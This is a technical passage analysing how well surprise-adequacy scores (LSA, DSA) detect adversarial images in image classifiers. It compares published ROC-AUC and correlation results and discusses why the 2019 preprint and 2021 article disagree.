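### Detection in the 2018 paper

Kim and colleagues trained a five-layer network on MNIST (99.31% accuracy) and a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 (82.27%). They attacked all 10,000 test images in each dataset with five methods. For each attack, they trained a separate detector on 1,000 images of each kind, as described earlier. The detectors used logistic regression, which turns a score into a probability. The table gives the ROC-AUC for DSA computed over all neurons.

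| Collection | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

DSA separated adversarial from clean images almost perfectly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it did clearly better than chance, but when a BIM-B image was paired with a clean one, the clean image had the more suspicious score 28% of the time. The clean images included the 18% that the network mislabelled without any attack. Those images tend to be more surprising than the rest, so DSA would probably have done better without them.

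Kim and colleagues then repeated the test with traces from one layer at a time. The next table shows the worst and best of the 11 layers they tried on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | LSA, worst layer | LSA, best layer | DSA, worst layer | DSA, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| BIM-A | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| BIM-B | 0.63 | 0.998 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| JSMA | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
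| Carlini-Wagner | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

LSA did badly on BIM-A in every layer. In the last pooling layer, it scored 0.52 on BIM-A and 0.998 on BIM-B. The two attacks use the same algorithm with different stopping rules, so the gap must come from how far each one goes before it stops.

In the three earlier layers on MNIST, LSA and DSA both reached at least 0.94 against every attack. In the last hidden layer, DSA stayed at 0.97 or above, but LSA fell to 0.82 on BIM-A and 0.38 on Carlini-Wagner. A plot of the sorted scores showed that the Carlini-Wagner images were less surprising than the clean ones.

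The near-perfect results in the early MNIST layers may be partly due to noise. The background of an MNIST digit is uniformly black, so even faint changes there are unusual, and Kim and colleagues did not test clean images with random noise added. Feinman and colleagues did, measuring density in the last hidden layer. On MNIST, 87% to 99% of adversarial images, depending on the attack, had a lower density than a copy of the same image with an equal amount of random noise, so at least in that layer, the score responds to more than noise.

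### More networks in the 2023 article

Kim and colleagues later added a network for photographs of house numbers and a 44-layer network for CIFAR-100. This table gives the ROC-AUC at the default layer they chose for each network. They report no results for JSMA images on CIFAR-100.

| Network and score | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LSA | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
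| MNIST, DSA | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| House numbers, LSA | 0.92 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| House numbers, DSA | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, LSA | 0.61 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-10, DSA | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100, LSA | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.62 | – | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, DSA | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.60 | – | 0.86 |

Some of these weak results reflect weak attacks more than failures of the surprise scores. The CIFAR-100 network labelled 50.5% of clean images correctly and still got 44.4% of the BIM-A images right, so the attack had changed few labels and there was little for a surprise score to miss.

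In the article, Kim and colleagues also concluded that every network was sensitive to the choice of layer and that deeper layers brought no clear benefit. This revised the 2018 paper, which stated that the choice of neurons had limited impact on LSA and that DSA benefits from deeper layers. The article covered more networks and added the Mahalanobis distance as a third score, and the deepest layer gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 combinations of network, score and attack. Of 736 ROC-AUC values, 11 were perfect and 15 were below 0.5.

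They recommended the Mahalanobis distance for general use because it needs the least computation of the three. But on CIFAR-10, it had the same weaknesses as LSA in the default layer, scoring 0.54 on BIM-A and 0.49 on Carlini-Wagner.

Their largest experiment used ImageNet and a trained network with 93 activation layers. They sorted 50,000 photographs by LSA and by Mahalanobis distance and found that accuracy fell as surprise rose. LSA took about four and a half hours, mostly to run the 1.28 million training images through the network. The Mahalanobis distance took 27 minutes with a tenth of the training images, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the full version's. They did not compute DSA, which would have required about 64 billion distances. The experiment supports surprise as a sign of ordinary mistakes in a large network, but it gives no evidence about attacks because it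 included no adversarial images.

### A result below chance

The most striking failure is the ROC-AUC of 0.38 for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST. The detector is a logistic regression with one input, so it can only keep the score's ranking of the images or reverse it, depending on whether the adversarial images had higher or lower scores in its training sample. Its ROC-AUC is therefore either the score's own ROC-AUC or one minus that value.

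*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested detectors that use dropout variance on CIFAR-10. A detector trained and tested on BIM-B reached an AUC of 0.973, but one trained on a fast gradient attack and tested on BIM-B reached only 0.027. The second detector ranked the images in almost exactly the reverse order because it had learned to treat high uncertainty as a sign of attack, while BIM-B images have unusually low uncertainty.

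Something similar probably happened in the 2023 article, where Kim and colleagues varied how many of the layer's 128 neurons they kept. These are the results for LSA on Carlini-Wagner images from MNIST:

| Neurons kept | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.615 |
| 70 | 0.616 |
| 111 | 0.645 |
| 120 | 0.336 |
| 128 | 0.689 |

There is no obvious reason why nine more neurons would ruin the score and another eight would restore it. Reversing the order changes 0.336 to 0.664, which falls between the neighbouring scores. Most likely, one logistic regression learned the opposite direction from the others. This could easily happen with a small training sample, and in the article's layer experiment, Kim and colleagues trained on only 1% of the images.

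The evidence that Carlini-Wagner images looked less surprising than clean ones comes from the plot in the 2018 paper, and the 0.38 adds little to it. Middling values call for the same caution. A trained classifier can reach 0.62 whether adversarial images are slightly more or slightly less surprising than clean ones, but a detector that flags only high surprise would work only if they are more surprising.

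### The size of the change

Perhaps a minimal attack changes the image too little for its activations to look unusual. Feinman and colleagues measured the average L2 change for the same five attacks on similar networks. On CIFAR-10, the average change was 0.48 for BIM-A, the attack with the weakest detection, and between 2.14 and 3.45 for the other four.

The size of the change to an image does not explain the other results. FGSM and JSMA changed CIFAR-10 images more than BIM-B did (2.74 and 3.45, against 2.14), yet LSA in the last pooling layer scored 0.63 on FGSM and 0.68 on JSMA, compared with 0.998 on BIM-B. On MNIST, BIM-A again made the smallest change, but DSA over all neurons detected it better than any other attack.

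An attack that changes the predicted class must also move the trace in the last hidden layer by some minimum distance. Suppose the correct class's logit exceeds another class's by *g*, and the weight vectors that produce the two logits from that layer differ by a vector of length *w*. For the other class to overtake the correct one, the trace has to move by at least *g*/*w*, however small the change in the pixels. If *g* is 4 and *w* is 2, the trace must move by at least 2. Whether a move of that size looks unusual depends on how widely the training traces are spread.

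### Landing among the wrong class

An altered 7 that the network labels a 2 would escape detection if its trace ended up among the traces of real 2s. Attacks do push traces toward the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues followed a few MNIST images through the steps of BIM and estimated the density of training traces around them at each step. The density fell for the correct class and rose for the wrong one, and the two curves usually crossed near the step at which the label changed. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a similar shift for photographs. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of many adversarial images lay far from those of real images of the original class, and the great majority had moved close to the target class.

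An attacker can also aim for this directly. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes an attack by Sabour and colleagues that alters an image until its activations in a chosen layer resemble those of a target image from another class. Pictures they reconstructed from the altered activations resembled the target image. If the match were exact, the altered image would have the same surprise in that layer as the target image, and that surprise may be ordinary.

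The five standard attacks have no such aim, and the BIM-B results suggest that they can overshoot. BIM-B goes furthest towards the wrong class, so it should be the hardest to detect if traces simply settled among the training examples there. LSA detected it almost perfectly on CIFAR-10. Kim and colleagues also tracked neuron boundary coverage, which rises when neurons leave the range of activations seen in training. Adding 1,000 BIM-B images to the test set raised it by very different amounts on the four networks:

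| Network | Coverage before | Coverage after | LSA's ROC-AUC on BIM-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 20.4% | 51.7% | 0.9997 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.7% | 37.1% | 0.996 |
| MNIST | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.9% | 17.1% | 0.62 |

LSA did better when coverage rose more. Adding BIM-A images had raised coverage on CIFAR-10 only from 6.6% to 6.7%. The pattern comes from only four networks, but it is consistent with BIM-B pushing activations past the training traces of the wrong class.

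Landing deep inside the wrong class doesn't explain the Carlini-Wagner images on MNIST either. If they landed there, their DSA would be low, because the nearest trace of the predicted class would be close and the other classes far away. But DSA scored 0.99 in the same layer where LSA scored 0.38.

### Comparing with the predicted class

Both scores compare an image with the class the network predicts, which is the wrong class after a successful attack. In the earlier example, class A is at 0 and 1, and class B is at 10 and 11. If an attack moves an image of class A to 9.8, its LSA is only 1.2 under class B but would be 40.3 under class A. A detector can't use the second number because the correct class isn't available to it.

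But the comparison helps when an attack doesn't move the image all the way to class B's traces. For example, an image at 6, just past the midpoint, has an LSA of 9.6 under class B.

LSA has a further problem that DSA avoids. LSA values are typically lower for classes whose traces are tightly packed, so if an attack tends to move images into such classes, their LSA may fall below that of typical clean images even though they fit their new class badly. This could explain why LSA and DSA disagreed so sharply on the Carlini-Wagner images, but it is a guess, because Kim and colleagues do not report LSA by class.

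### Far from the data or near a boundary

An image can be close to a decision boundary and still look like the training data. This happens where classes overlap, because some training images there also lie near the boundary. A minimal attack on a CIFAR-10 image may leave it in a region that already contains many ordinary, ambiguous photographs.

The results for BIM-A fit this account. In the 2023 article, DSA's ROC-AUC on BIM-A was 0.99 on a network with 99% clean accuracy, 0.81 at 93%, 0.71 at 82% and 0.53 at 51%. When a network separates its classes well, few training traces should lie between them, so an adversarial image there stands out. But the average change BIM-A made to an image in Feinman and colleagues' tests also fell, from 2.62 on MNIST to 0.83 on house numbers and 0.48 on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 the attack mostly failed. These results therefore don't show whether overlapping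 classes or smaller changes lowered the scores. Neither group counted the training traces near each boundary, which would be a direct test.

Comparing LSA with DSA gives better evidence. LSA measures only how rare a trace is, whereas DSA also depends on how close the nearest other class is. Suppose class A has traces at 0 and 1, and class B has traces at 10 and 20. Two new images, at 6 and 24, are both labelled B. Each is 4 away from the nearest B trace and 14 from the other, so they have the same LSA. But DSA is higher for the image at 6, which lies between the classes (4/9, or 0.44), than for the image at 24, which lies beyond class B (4/19, or 0.21).

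DSA should therefore do relatively well on attacks that stop near the boundary, and LSA on attacks that overshoot. This pattern held in all 11 layers on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 paper, where DSA beat LSA on BIM-A and Carlini-Wagner, and LSA beat DSA on BIM-B. It did not hold in the last hidden layer on MNIST, where DSA did better on both versions of BIM. Still, the CIFAR-10 pattern is the strongest sign in these results that rarity and closeness to a boundary are different properties, and that LSA measures only rarity.

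### The choice of layer

Some of the failures come from a poor choice of layer. On MNIST, switching from the last hidden layer to the pooling layer raised LSA's result on Carlini-Wagner images from 0.38 to 0.996. On CIFAR-10, changing the layer raised its result on FGSM images from 0.59 to 0.93. But no layer brought LSA above 0.63 on BIM-A images.

The best layer also depends on the attack. For LSA on CIFAR-10, the first pooling layer worked best against FGSM and the last pooling layer worked best against BIM-B. When the attack isn't known in advance, the same layer has to be used for all of them. The best single layer averaged 0.79 for LSA and 0.83 for DSA over the five attacks. Choosing the best layer for each attack would raise those averages to 0.84 and 0.86. The default layer in the 2023 article was a bad choice for LSA on CIFAR-10, since it averaged only 0.69 in the 2018 results.

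DSA can use all neurons instead of a chosen layer, but this averaged 0.81, slightly worse than the best layer. It did slightly better on BIM-A but much worse on BIM-B, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.90.

Newer detectors combine layers in other ways. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) looks for inconsistencies between layers. *NeuroTrace* (2026) represents the flow of activations through the whole network as a graph, arguing that single-layer signals miss how an attack's effects spread. LSA and DSA are still used unmodified. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both among 15 methods for choosing test images. Its adversarial MNIST images come in equal parts from FGSM, BIM and PGD, and a single result for such a mix can hide large differences between attacks.

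### Bandwidth and the limits of density

Scott's Rule may also have given LSA a poor bandwidth. Ma, Li and colleagues tuned the bandwidth of a similar density score and found that the best value varied widely, from 3.79 on MNIST to 1.0 on house numbers and 0.26 on CIFAR-10. The table compares their tuned score with LSA, both measured in the last hidden layer of a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network.

| Attack | LSA with Scott's Rule | Density with tuned bandwidth |
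|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| BIM-A | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| BIM-B | 0.996 | 0.987 |
| JSMA | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.62 | 0.91 |

The large gain on Carlini-Wagner suggests that the way LSA estimates density causes some of its failures. The comparison is loose, because Ma, Li and colleagues trained their own network, used a kernel of a different shape, left out clean images that the network mislabelled and added noisy images to the negatives. But BIM-A remained hard to detect after tuning, and it was also hard for DSA, which has no bandwidth to tune.

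Density can miss a difference at any bandwidth. Ma, Li and colleagues drew two points, one adversarial and one normal, with the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. The neighbours were arranged differently, though. The researchers proposed measuring this with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance:

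LID = −1 / ((1/*k*) Σ ln(*rᵢ* / *rₖ*))

Here *rᵢ* is the distance to the *i*-th nearest neighbour and *k* is the number of neighbours used. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius includes about four times as many neighbours, so the LID is about 2. In a solid volume, it includes eight times as many, so the LID is about 3. Ma, Li and colleagues argued that an adversarial image lies just off the surface formed by the normal data, so its neighbours spread in more directions. In their drawing, the normal point had a LID of 1.53 and the adversarial point had a LID of 4.36.

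On CIFAR-10, LID raised the ROC-AUC from 0.68 to 0.83 on BIM-A and from 0.91 to 0.99 on Carlini-Wagner. The activations of these images therefore contain signs of the attack that the density score missed. Some of the gain may come from using more layers, since the LID detector combined values from all of them. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested LID on attacks of varying confidence and on images made to fool a different network. They found that LID had limited ability to characterise adversarial images and was ineffective on those made with another network.

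### Whether uncertainty and surprise have opposite blind spots

If surprise misses images near the boundary and uncertainty misses images far past it, each measure would catch the images the other misses. Feinman and colleagues tested this by comparing each adversarial image with its clean original. The table shows how often dropout variance rose and how often density fell (lower density means higher surprise).

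| Attack | MNIST, uncertainty rose | MNIST, surprise rose | CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose | CIFAR-10, surprise rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

On CIFAR-10, BIM-B almost always lowered uncertainty and raised surprise, which supports one half of the idea well. The other half has much weaker support, because surprise still rose on three quarters of the BIM-A images from CIFAR-10, only slightly less often than uncertainty, and on MNIST the two did equally well. An adversarial image that scores higher than its original may still go undetected, because other clean images may score even higher, but these results show that surprise usually responds to minimal attacks. This differs sharply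 from the near-zero correlations that Ma, Papadakis and colleagues reported for surprise in their 2019 preprint.

Combining density and dropout variance seems to help more across different attacks than within a single attack. Ma, Li and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack on CIFAR-10, and using both scores never improved on the better one by more than 0.024. On BIM-A, the combination reached 0.813, compared with 0.816 for dropout variance alone. When Feinman and colleagues pooled all the attacks, the combination did better than either score alone.

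These experiments used dropout variance rather than softmax scores, and Kim and colleagues computed no uncertainty score for the images in their tables. The idea that softmax scores miss the adversarial images that surprise scores catch, and vice versa, is therefore an inference from where the attacks stop.

Some adversarial images may escape both density and uncertainty scores. Feinman and colleagues described three places where an adversarial image could lie. If it is far from the wrong class's training data, the density score should detect it. If it is close to both that data and the decision boundary, the uncertainty score should detect it. The third place is a pocket close to the wrong class's data but far from the boundary, where the image's trace resembles those of the training data and the network is confident.

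## The 2019 preprint and 2021 article behind the claim that surprise fails

In Kim and colleagues' experiments, surprise failed only for certain attacks, layers and networks. But Ma and colleagues reported in the 2019 preprint of *Test Selection for Deep Learning Systems* that both surprise scores were close to useless on every set of images. In the peer-reviewed version, published under the same title in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in 2021, they found that both scores usually worked.

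In both versions, Ma and colleagues aimed to choose images for people to label, so a good score had to pick out misclassified images, whether clean or adversarial. They note in the preprint that detecting adversarial images is outside its scope. Most of the evidence about adversarial images in the two versions comes from test sets in which those images made up most of the errors.

### Near-zero correlations in the preprint

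For the preprint, Ma and colleagues trained a ten-layer version of the standard VGG16 design on CIFAR-10 (92.32% accuracy) and another network on Fashion-MNIST (92.88%). They label Fashion-MNIST as "MNIST" in their tables, although they had left out the MNIST handwritten digits as too easy. They attacked the test images with FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool, and combined the clean test images with the attacked images from one method at a time.

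They then measured how well each score's ranking matched the network's errors, using Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On CIFAR-10 with FGSM, it was 0.66 for maximum probability, −0.14 for LSA and −0.01 for DSA. Maximum probability should be high and surprise low when the label is correct, so all three correlations had the expected sign, though DSA's was close to zero. In the table, a positive value always means that misclassified images looked more suspicious.

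| Images | Maximum probability | KL score | Dropout variance | Weighted variance | LSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean only | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 + DeepFool | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 + FGSM | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 + JSMA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean only | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
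| Fashion-MNIST + DeepFool | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST + FGSM | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST + JSMA | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The highest correlation for either surprise score is 0.14, half the lowest correlation for any uncertainty score. Ma and colleagues suggested that surprise scores select a varied set of images, which need not lie near the boundaries between classes.

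The preprint is unclear about how many adversarial images these figures cover. According to its text, each attack doubled the test set of 10,000 images, but the table caption gives 5,000 adversarial images.

### Strong correlations in the article

For the article, Ma and colleagues trained eight networks, with accuracies from 89% to 99.6%. They trained three designs on MNIST and again on Fashion-MNIST, and two other designs on CIFAR-10. They added two attacks, BIM and Carlini-Wagner.

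Over the 40 combinations of network and attack, the correlations were 0.64 to 0.78 for maximum probability, 0.47 to 0.70 for DSA and −0.06 to 0.67 for LSA. Maximum probability had a higher correlation than DSA in all 40, and DSA had a higher correlation than LSA in 38. Ma and colleagues concluded that uncertainty and surprise scores can both separate correctly labelled clean images from misclassified images, whether clean or adversarial.

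The rest of the article does not fully reflect this result. Its introduction still describes the correlation for surprise as weak, in nearly the same words as the preprint, and its abstract describes uncertainty scores as three times stronger than surprise. Someone who read only those two sections would take away the preprint's finding.

### Converting the correlations to ROC-AUC

Neither version reports a ROC-AUC, but tau-b can be converted to one. Suppose a test set has *N* images and the network misclassifies a share *q* of them. There are about *N*²/2 pairs of images, and *q*(1 − *q*)*N*² of these contain one correctly classified image and one misclassified one. If *A* is the ROC-AUC for detecting misclassified images, the score puts a share *A* of these mixed pairs in the right order and 1 − *A* in the wrong order. Correctly ordered pairs therefore outnumber wrongly ordered ones by (2*A*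 − 1)*q*(1 − *q*)*N*².

Tau-b divides this difference by the square root of a product: the number of pairs with different scores times the number of mixed pairs. If no two images have the same score, all *N*²/2 pairs have different scores, and *N* cancels:

tau-b = (2*A* − 1) × √(2*q*(1 − *q*))

So even a perfect score, with *A* = 1, can only reach √(2*q*(1 − *q*)). This maximum is 0.71 when half of the images are misclassified and 0.38 when 8% are.

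The table applies the formula to the article's FGSM results, assuming 10,000 clean images and 10,000 adversarial images, with every adversarial image misclassified. The ROC-AUC columns are estimates calculated from the published correlations, not results that Ma and colleagues reported. WLeNet is a version of LeNet with more filters, and the MLP has no convolutional layers.

| Network | Tau-b, maximum probability | Tau-b, DSA | Tau-b, LSA | ROC-AUC, maximum probability | ROC-AUC, DSA | ROC-AUC, LSA |
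|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.775 | 0.665 | 0.436 | – | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.766 | 0.672 | 0.629 | – | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| WLeNet, MNIST | 0.723 | 0.700 | 0.546 | – | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| MLP, Fashion-MNIST | 0.674 | 0.593 | −0.059 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.666 | 0.580 | 0.436 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| WLeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.688 | 0.626 | 0.322 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
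| VGG10, CIFAR-10 | 0.704 | 0.498 | 0.494 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| NetInNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.673 | 0.604 | 0.479 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

DSA is a good score on every network, though maximum probability is better. LSA is more erratic. On the Fashion-MNIST MLP, it stayed between −0.06 and 0.13 for all five attacks, while DSA reached at least 0.58 on the same images. This is the only clear failure of a surprise score in the article, and Ma and colleagues do not explain it.

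The ceiling also affects some of their other comparisons. In both versions, they observe that correlations are much stronger when the test set includes adversarial images, and they attribute this to noise that the network never saw in training. But on the preprint's CIFAR-10 network, adding 10,000 adversarial images also raises the ceiling from 0.38 to 0.71. The correlation for maximum probability roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.66, while its estimated ROC-AUC rose only from 0.93 to 0.97.

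### Tied scores and impossible figures

The missing entries in the table are for correlations above 0.71, which no score without ties can reach. Ties raise tau-b because they reduce the number of pairs with different scores. If a share *t* of all pairs are tied, the formula becomes:

tau-b = (2*A* − 1) × √(2*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *t*))

MNIST networks are often so confident that the largest probability rounds to exactly 1, so many images probably tie on maximum probability. On the MLP, the measure's correlation of 0.775 would require at least 41% of all images to share one value, if the other ties are negligible. Some images may tie on the other networks too, which would make the estimated ROC-AUC for maximum probability slightly too high. DSA should have almost no ties because it is a ratio of two distances.

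The effect is greatest for the KL score, which gives the same value to every image whose label never changes over the 50 dropout passes. WLeNet misclassified only 43 of the 10,000 clean MNIST images, so a score without ties could have a correlation with errors of at most 0.093. DSA scored 0.090, which corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.99. The KL score reached 0.277, and from such results Ma and colleagues describe it and maximum probability as up to three times more correlated with errors than the other scores. But if 97% of the images tied, a correlation of 0.277 would correspond to a ROC-AUC of only 0.86, so the KL score could have ranked the errors worse than DSA despite having three times its correlation.

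Ties can't explain the Carlini-Wagner results. Ma and colleagues report that they made only 1,000 adversarial images with this attack because it was slow, and added them to the 10,000 clean ones. For WLeNet on MNIST, 9% of the images would then be misclassified, and the ceiling on the correlation would be 0.41. The reported correlation for DSA is 0.70, which requires at least 42% of the images to be misclassified. DSA's correlation exceeds the ceiling for the stated mix on seven of the eight networks. The actual test sets must have been much more balanced, perhaps because Ma and colleagues used fewer clean images for this attack.

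By contrast, the uncertainty about the preprint's sample size hardly matters. Assuming 5,000 adversarial images instead of 10,000 raises the estimated ROC-AUC on CIFAR-10 with FGSM from 0.97 to 0.98 for maximum probability and leaves it at 0.60 for LSA and 0.51 for DSA.

### What changed between the versions

Ma and colleagues do not mention in the article that their result for surprise had changed, let alone explain why. The two texts differ in several ways that could matter:

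| | 2019 preprint | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | Two | Eight, from five designs |
| Attacks | FGSM, JSMA, DeepFool | The same three, BIM and Carlini-Wagner |
| Program for LSA and DSA | Their own | The one released by Kim and colleagues |
| Training traces used for LSA | All classes | Predicted class only |
| DSA denominator | Distance from the new image to the nearest other class | Distance from the reference trace to the nearest other class |

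The new networks and attacks can't be the main cause, because the result also changed where the two versions overlap. Both include a ten-layer VGG network for CIFAR-10 with about 92% accuracy. The preprint's Fashion-MNIST network seems to be the article's WLeNet, since both were trained with Adam and reached 92.88% accuracy. The next table compares estimated ROC-AUC values for these two pairs of networks.

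| Images | Maximum probability, 2019 | Maximum probability, 2021 | DSA, 2019 | DSA, 2021 | LSA, 2019 | LSA, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean only | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 + FGSM | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clean only | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Fashion-MNIST + FGSM | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

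On clean Fashion-MNIST images, maximum probability gave almost the same result in both versions, while DSA rose from near chance in the preprint to 0.90 in the article. No attack was involved, so the cause must lie in how Ma and colleagues computed DSA. Their retraining experiments, which also used no adversarial images, support this. In both versions, they repeatedly added the 5,000 most uncertain or most surprising images to the training data. Choosing images by surprise worked better than choosing at random in the article, but not in the preprint.

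### Possible causes of the reversal

Both versions print the formula for LSA without the minus sign and the logarithm, so that a high value would mean a familiar image. This can't explain why the results differ, since the slip is in both. It also has little bearing on a rank correlation, because replacing a density with minus its logarithm reverses the order of the images and leaves the strength of the correlation unchanged. (Very small densities could round to zero and tie, but DSA uses no density at all.)

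The switch to the predicted class may account for some of LSA's improvement. In the earlier example, class A has traces at 0 and 1, and class B has traces at 10 and 11. Suppose an attack leaves an image's trace at 2 but makes the network label it B. With a bandwidth of 1, the image has an ordinary LSA of 2.6 when compared with all four traces, but an LSA of 33.6 when compared with class B alone. A minimal attack may well produce such images, since it alters the image as little as possible to change the label. But DSA already used the predicted class in the preprint, so the switch can't explain its larger reversal.

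The new denominator for DSA is no better an explanation. For the same image, the preprint's formula divides a distance of 8 by a distance of 1 and gives 8, while the article's divides 8 by 9 and gives 0.89. A clean image of class B at 9.8 scores about 0.02 under both. The preprint's formula should therefore have been at least as good as the article's at flagging images between two classes.

Another possibility is the choice of neurons. Ma and colleagues define DSA over all neurons in both versions, but Kim, Feldt and Yoo's example program uses only the last hidden layer by default. If Ma and colleagues kept that default for the article, they measured DSA on different neurons than in the preprint. But this would hardly reduce DSA to chance, since DSA over all neurons had worked on CIFAR-10 for Kim and colleagues.

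Random differences in training are also too small to explain the gap of more than 0.3 between the preprint's and the article's ROC-AUC for DSA on FGSM images. Across the 100 networks that Weiss and colleagues trained, this ROC-AUC varied by only 0.023.

The remaining possible explanation is a mistake or an unsuitable setting in the preprint's own program, which Ma and colleagues wrote with the general-purpose libraries NumPy and scikit-learn and describe in a single sentence. Either would explain why DSA failed on clean and adversarial images alike while the uncertainty scores worked. One possible sign of a mistake is that the preprint's definition takes the reference trace from a set called *X*, which it never defines, whereas the article takes it from the training images. If the program searched the test images, the closest neighbours of adversarial images could have been other adversarial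 images, which would have made them appear unsurprising. However, the *X* may just be a misprint, and the cause remains a guess until both programs are run on the same networks.

More evidence supports the article's result than the preprint's, but that evidence is less independent than it looks. Weiss and colleagues' program is a faster version of Kim and colleagues' own, so three sets of positive results for LSA and DSA depend on one design. Feinman and colleagues' separate work with density also found that surprise usually rises under attack. Kim and colleagues could have addressed the disagreement in their 2023 article, but it cites neither version.

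### Scores along the steps of an attack

For the preprint, Ma and colleagues also ran the FGSM attack on ten images from each collection, increasing the change until the label flipped, and plotted each score after every step. The uncertainty scores showed uncertainty growing steadily, but LSA and DSA showed no consistent trend.

For the article, they repeated this with 600 images and two attacks, which gave 3,603 intermediate images from FGSM and about 18,000 from Carlini-Wagner. They calculated the Spearman correlation, another rank correlation, between each score and the step number. This time surprise also correlated strongly with the step number, although weighted variance had the strongest correlation.

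These results cover only the approach to the decision boundary, because both attacks ended soon after the label changed.

### Tests on adversarial images alone

A harder test is to separate altered images that fool the network from those that don't. For the preprint, Ma and colleagues ran FGSM on 100 images from each collection. For each image, they kept the first version that the network mislabelled and the version from the step before, which it still labelled correctly. The table gives the Kendall correlations. Positive values again indicate the useful direction.

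| Score | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout variance | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| KL score | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Weighted variance | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Maximum probability | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| LSA | −0.14 | 0.02 |
| DSA | −0.05 | −0.06 |

According to the preprint's text, no score performed well on either collection. That is true of Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the three dropout scores did very well. With half of the images misclassified, a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.96.

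Maximum probability was unlikely to work in this test, because the top two classes are almost tied both just before and just after the label changes. Dropout might do better if switching off neurons tends to undo the attack, since the label would then vary between passes mainly for the final image. But that doesn't explain why dropout helped only on CIFAR-10.

The article's test was easier because Ma and colleagues compared the final images with images from every step, including early ones that had hardly changed. The next table shows the range of correlations across the eight networks.

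| Score | FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.66 to 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.66 |
| DSA | 0.43 to 0.63 | 0.18 to 0.59 |
| LSA | 0.06 to 0.58 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| KL score | 0.23 to 0.70 | 0.06 to 0.51 |

Maximum probability was the best score in 13 of the 16 cases. DSA beat it in two, both for LeNet under Carlini-Wagner, with correlations of 0.59 against 0.58 on MNIST and 0.443 against 0.437 on Fashion-MNIST. Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker Carlini-Wagner results to the small changes this attack makes, which leave the final images close to the intermediate ones. These correlations can't be converted to ROC-AUC values, because the share of misclassified images differed between networks and the article gives only a range for it.

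### Whether the attacks favoured maximum probability

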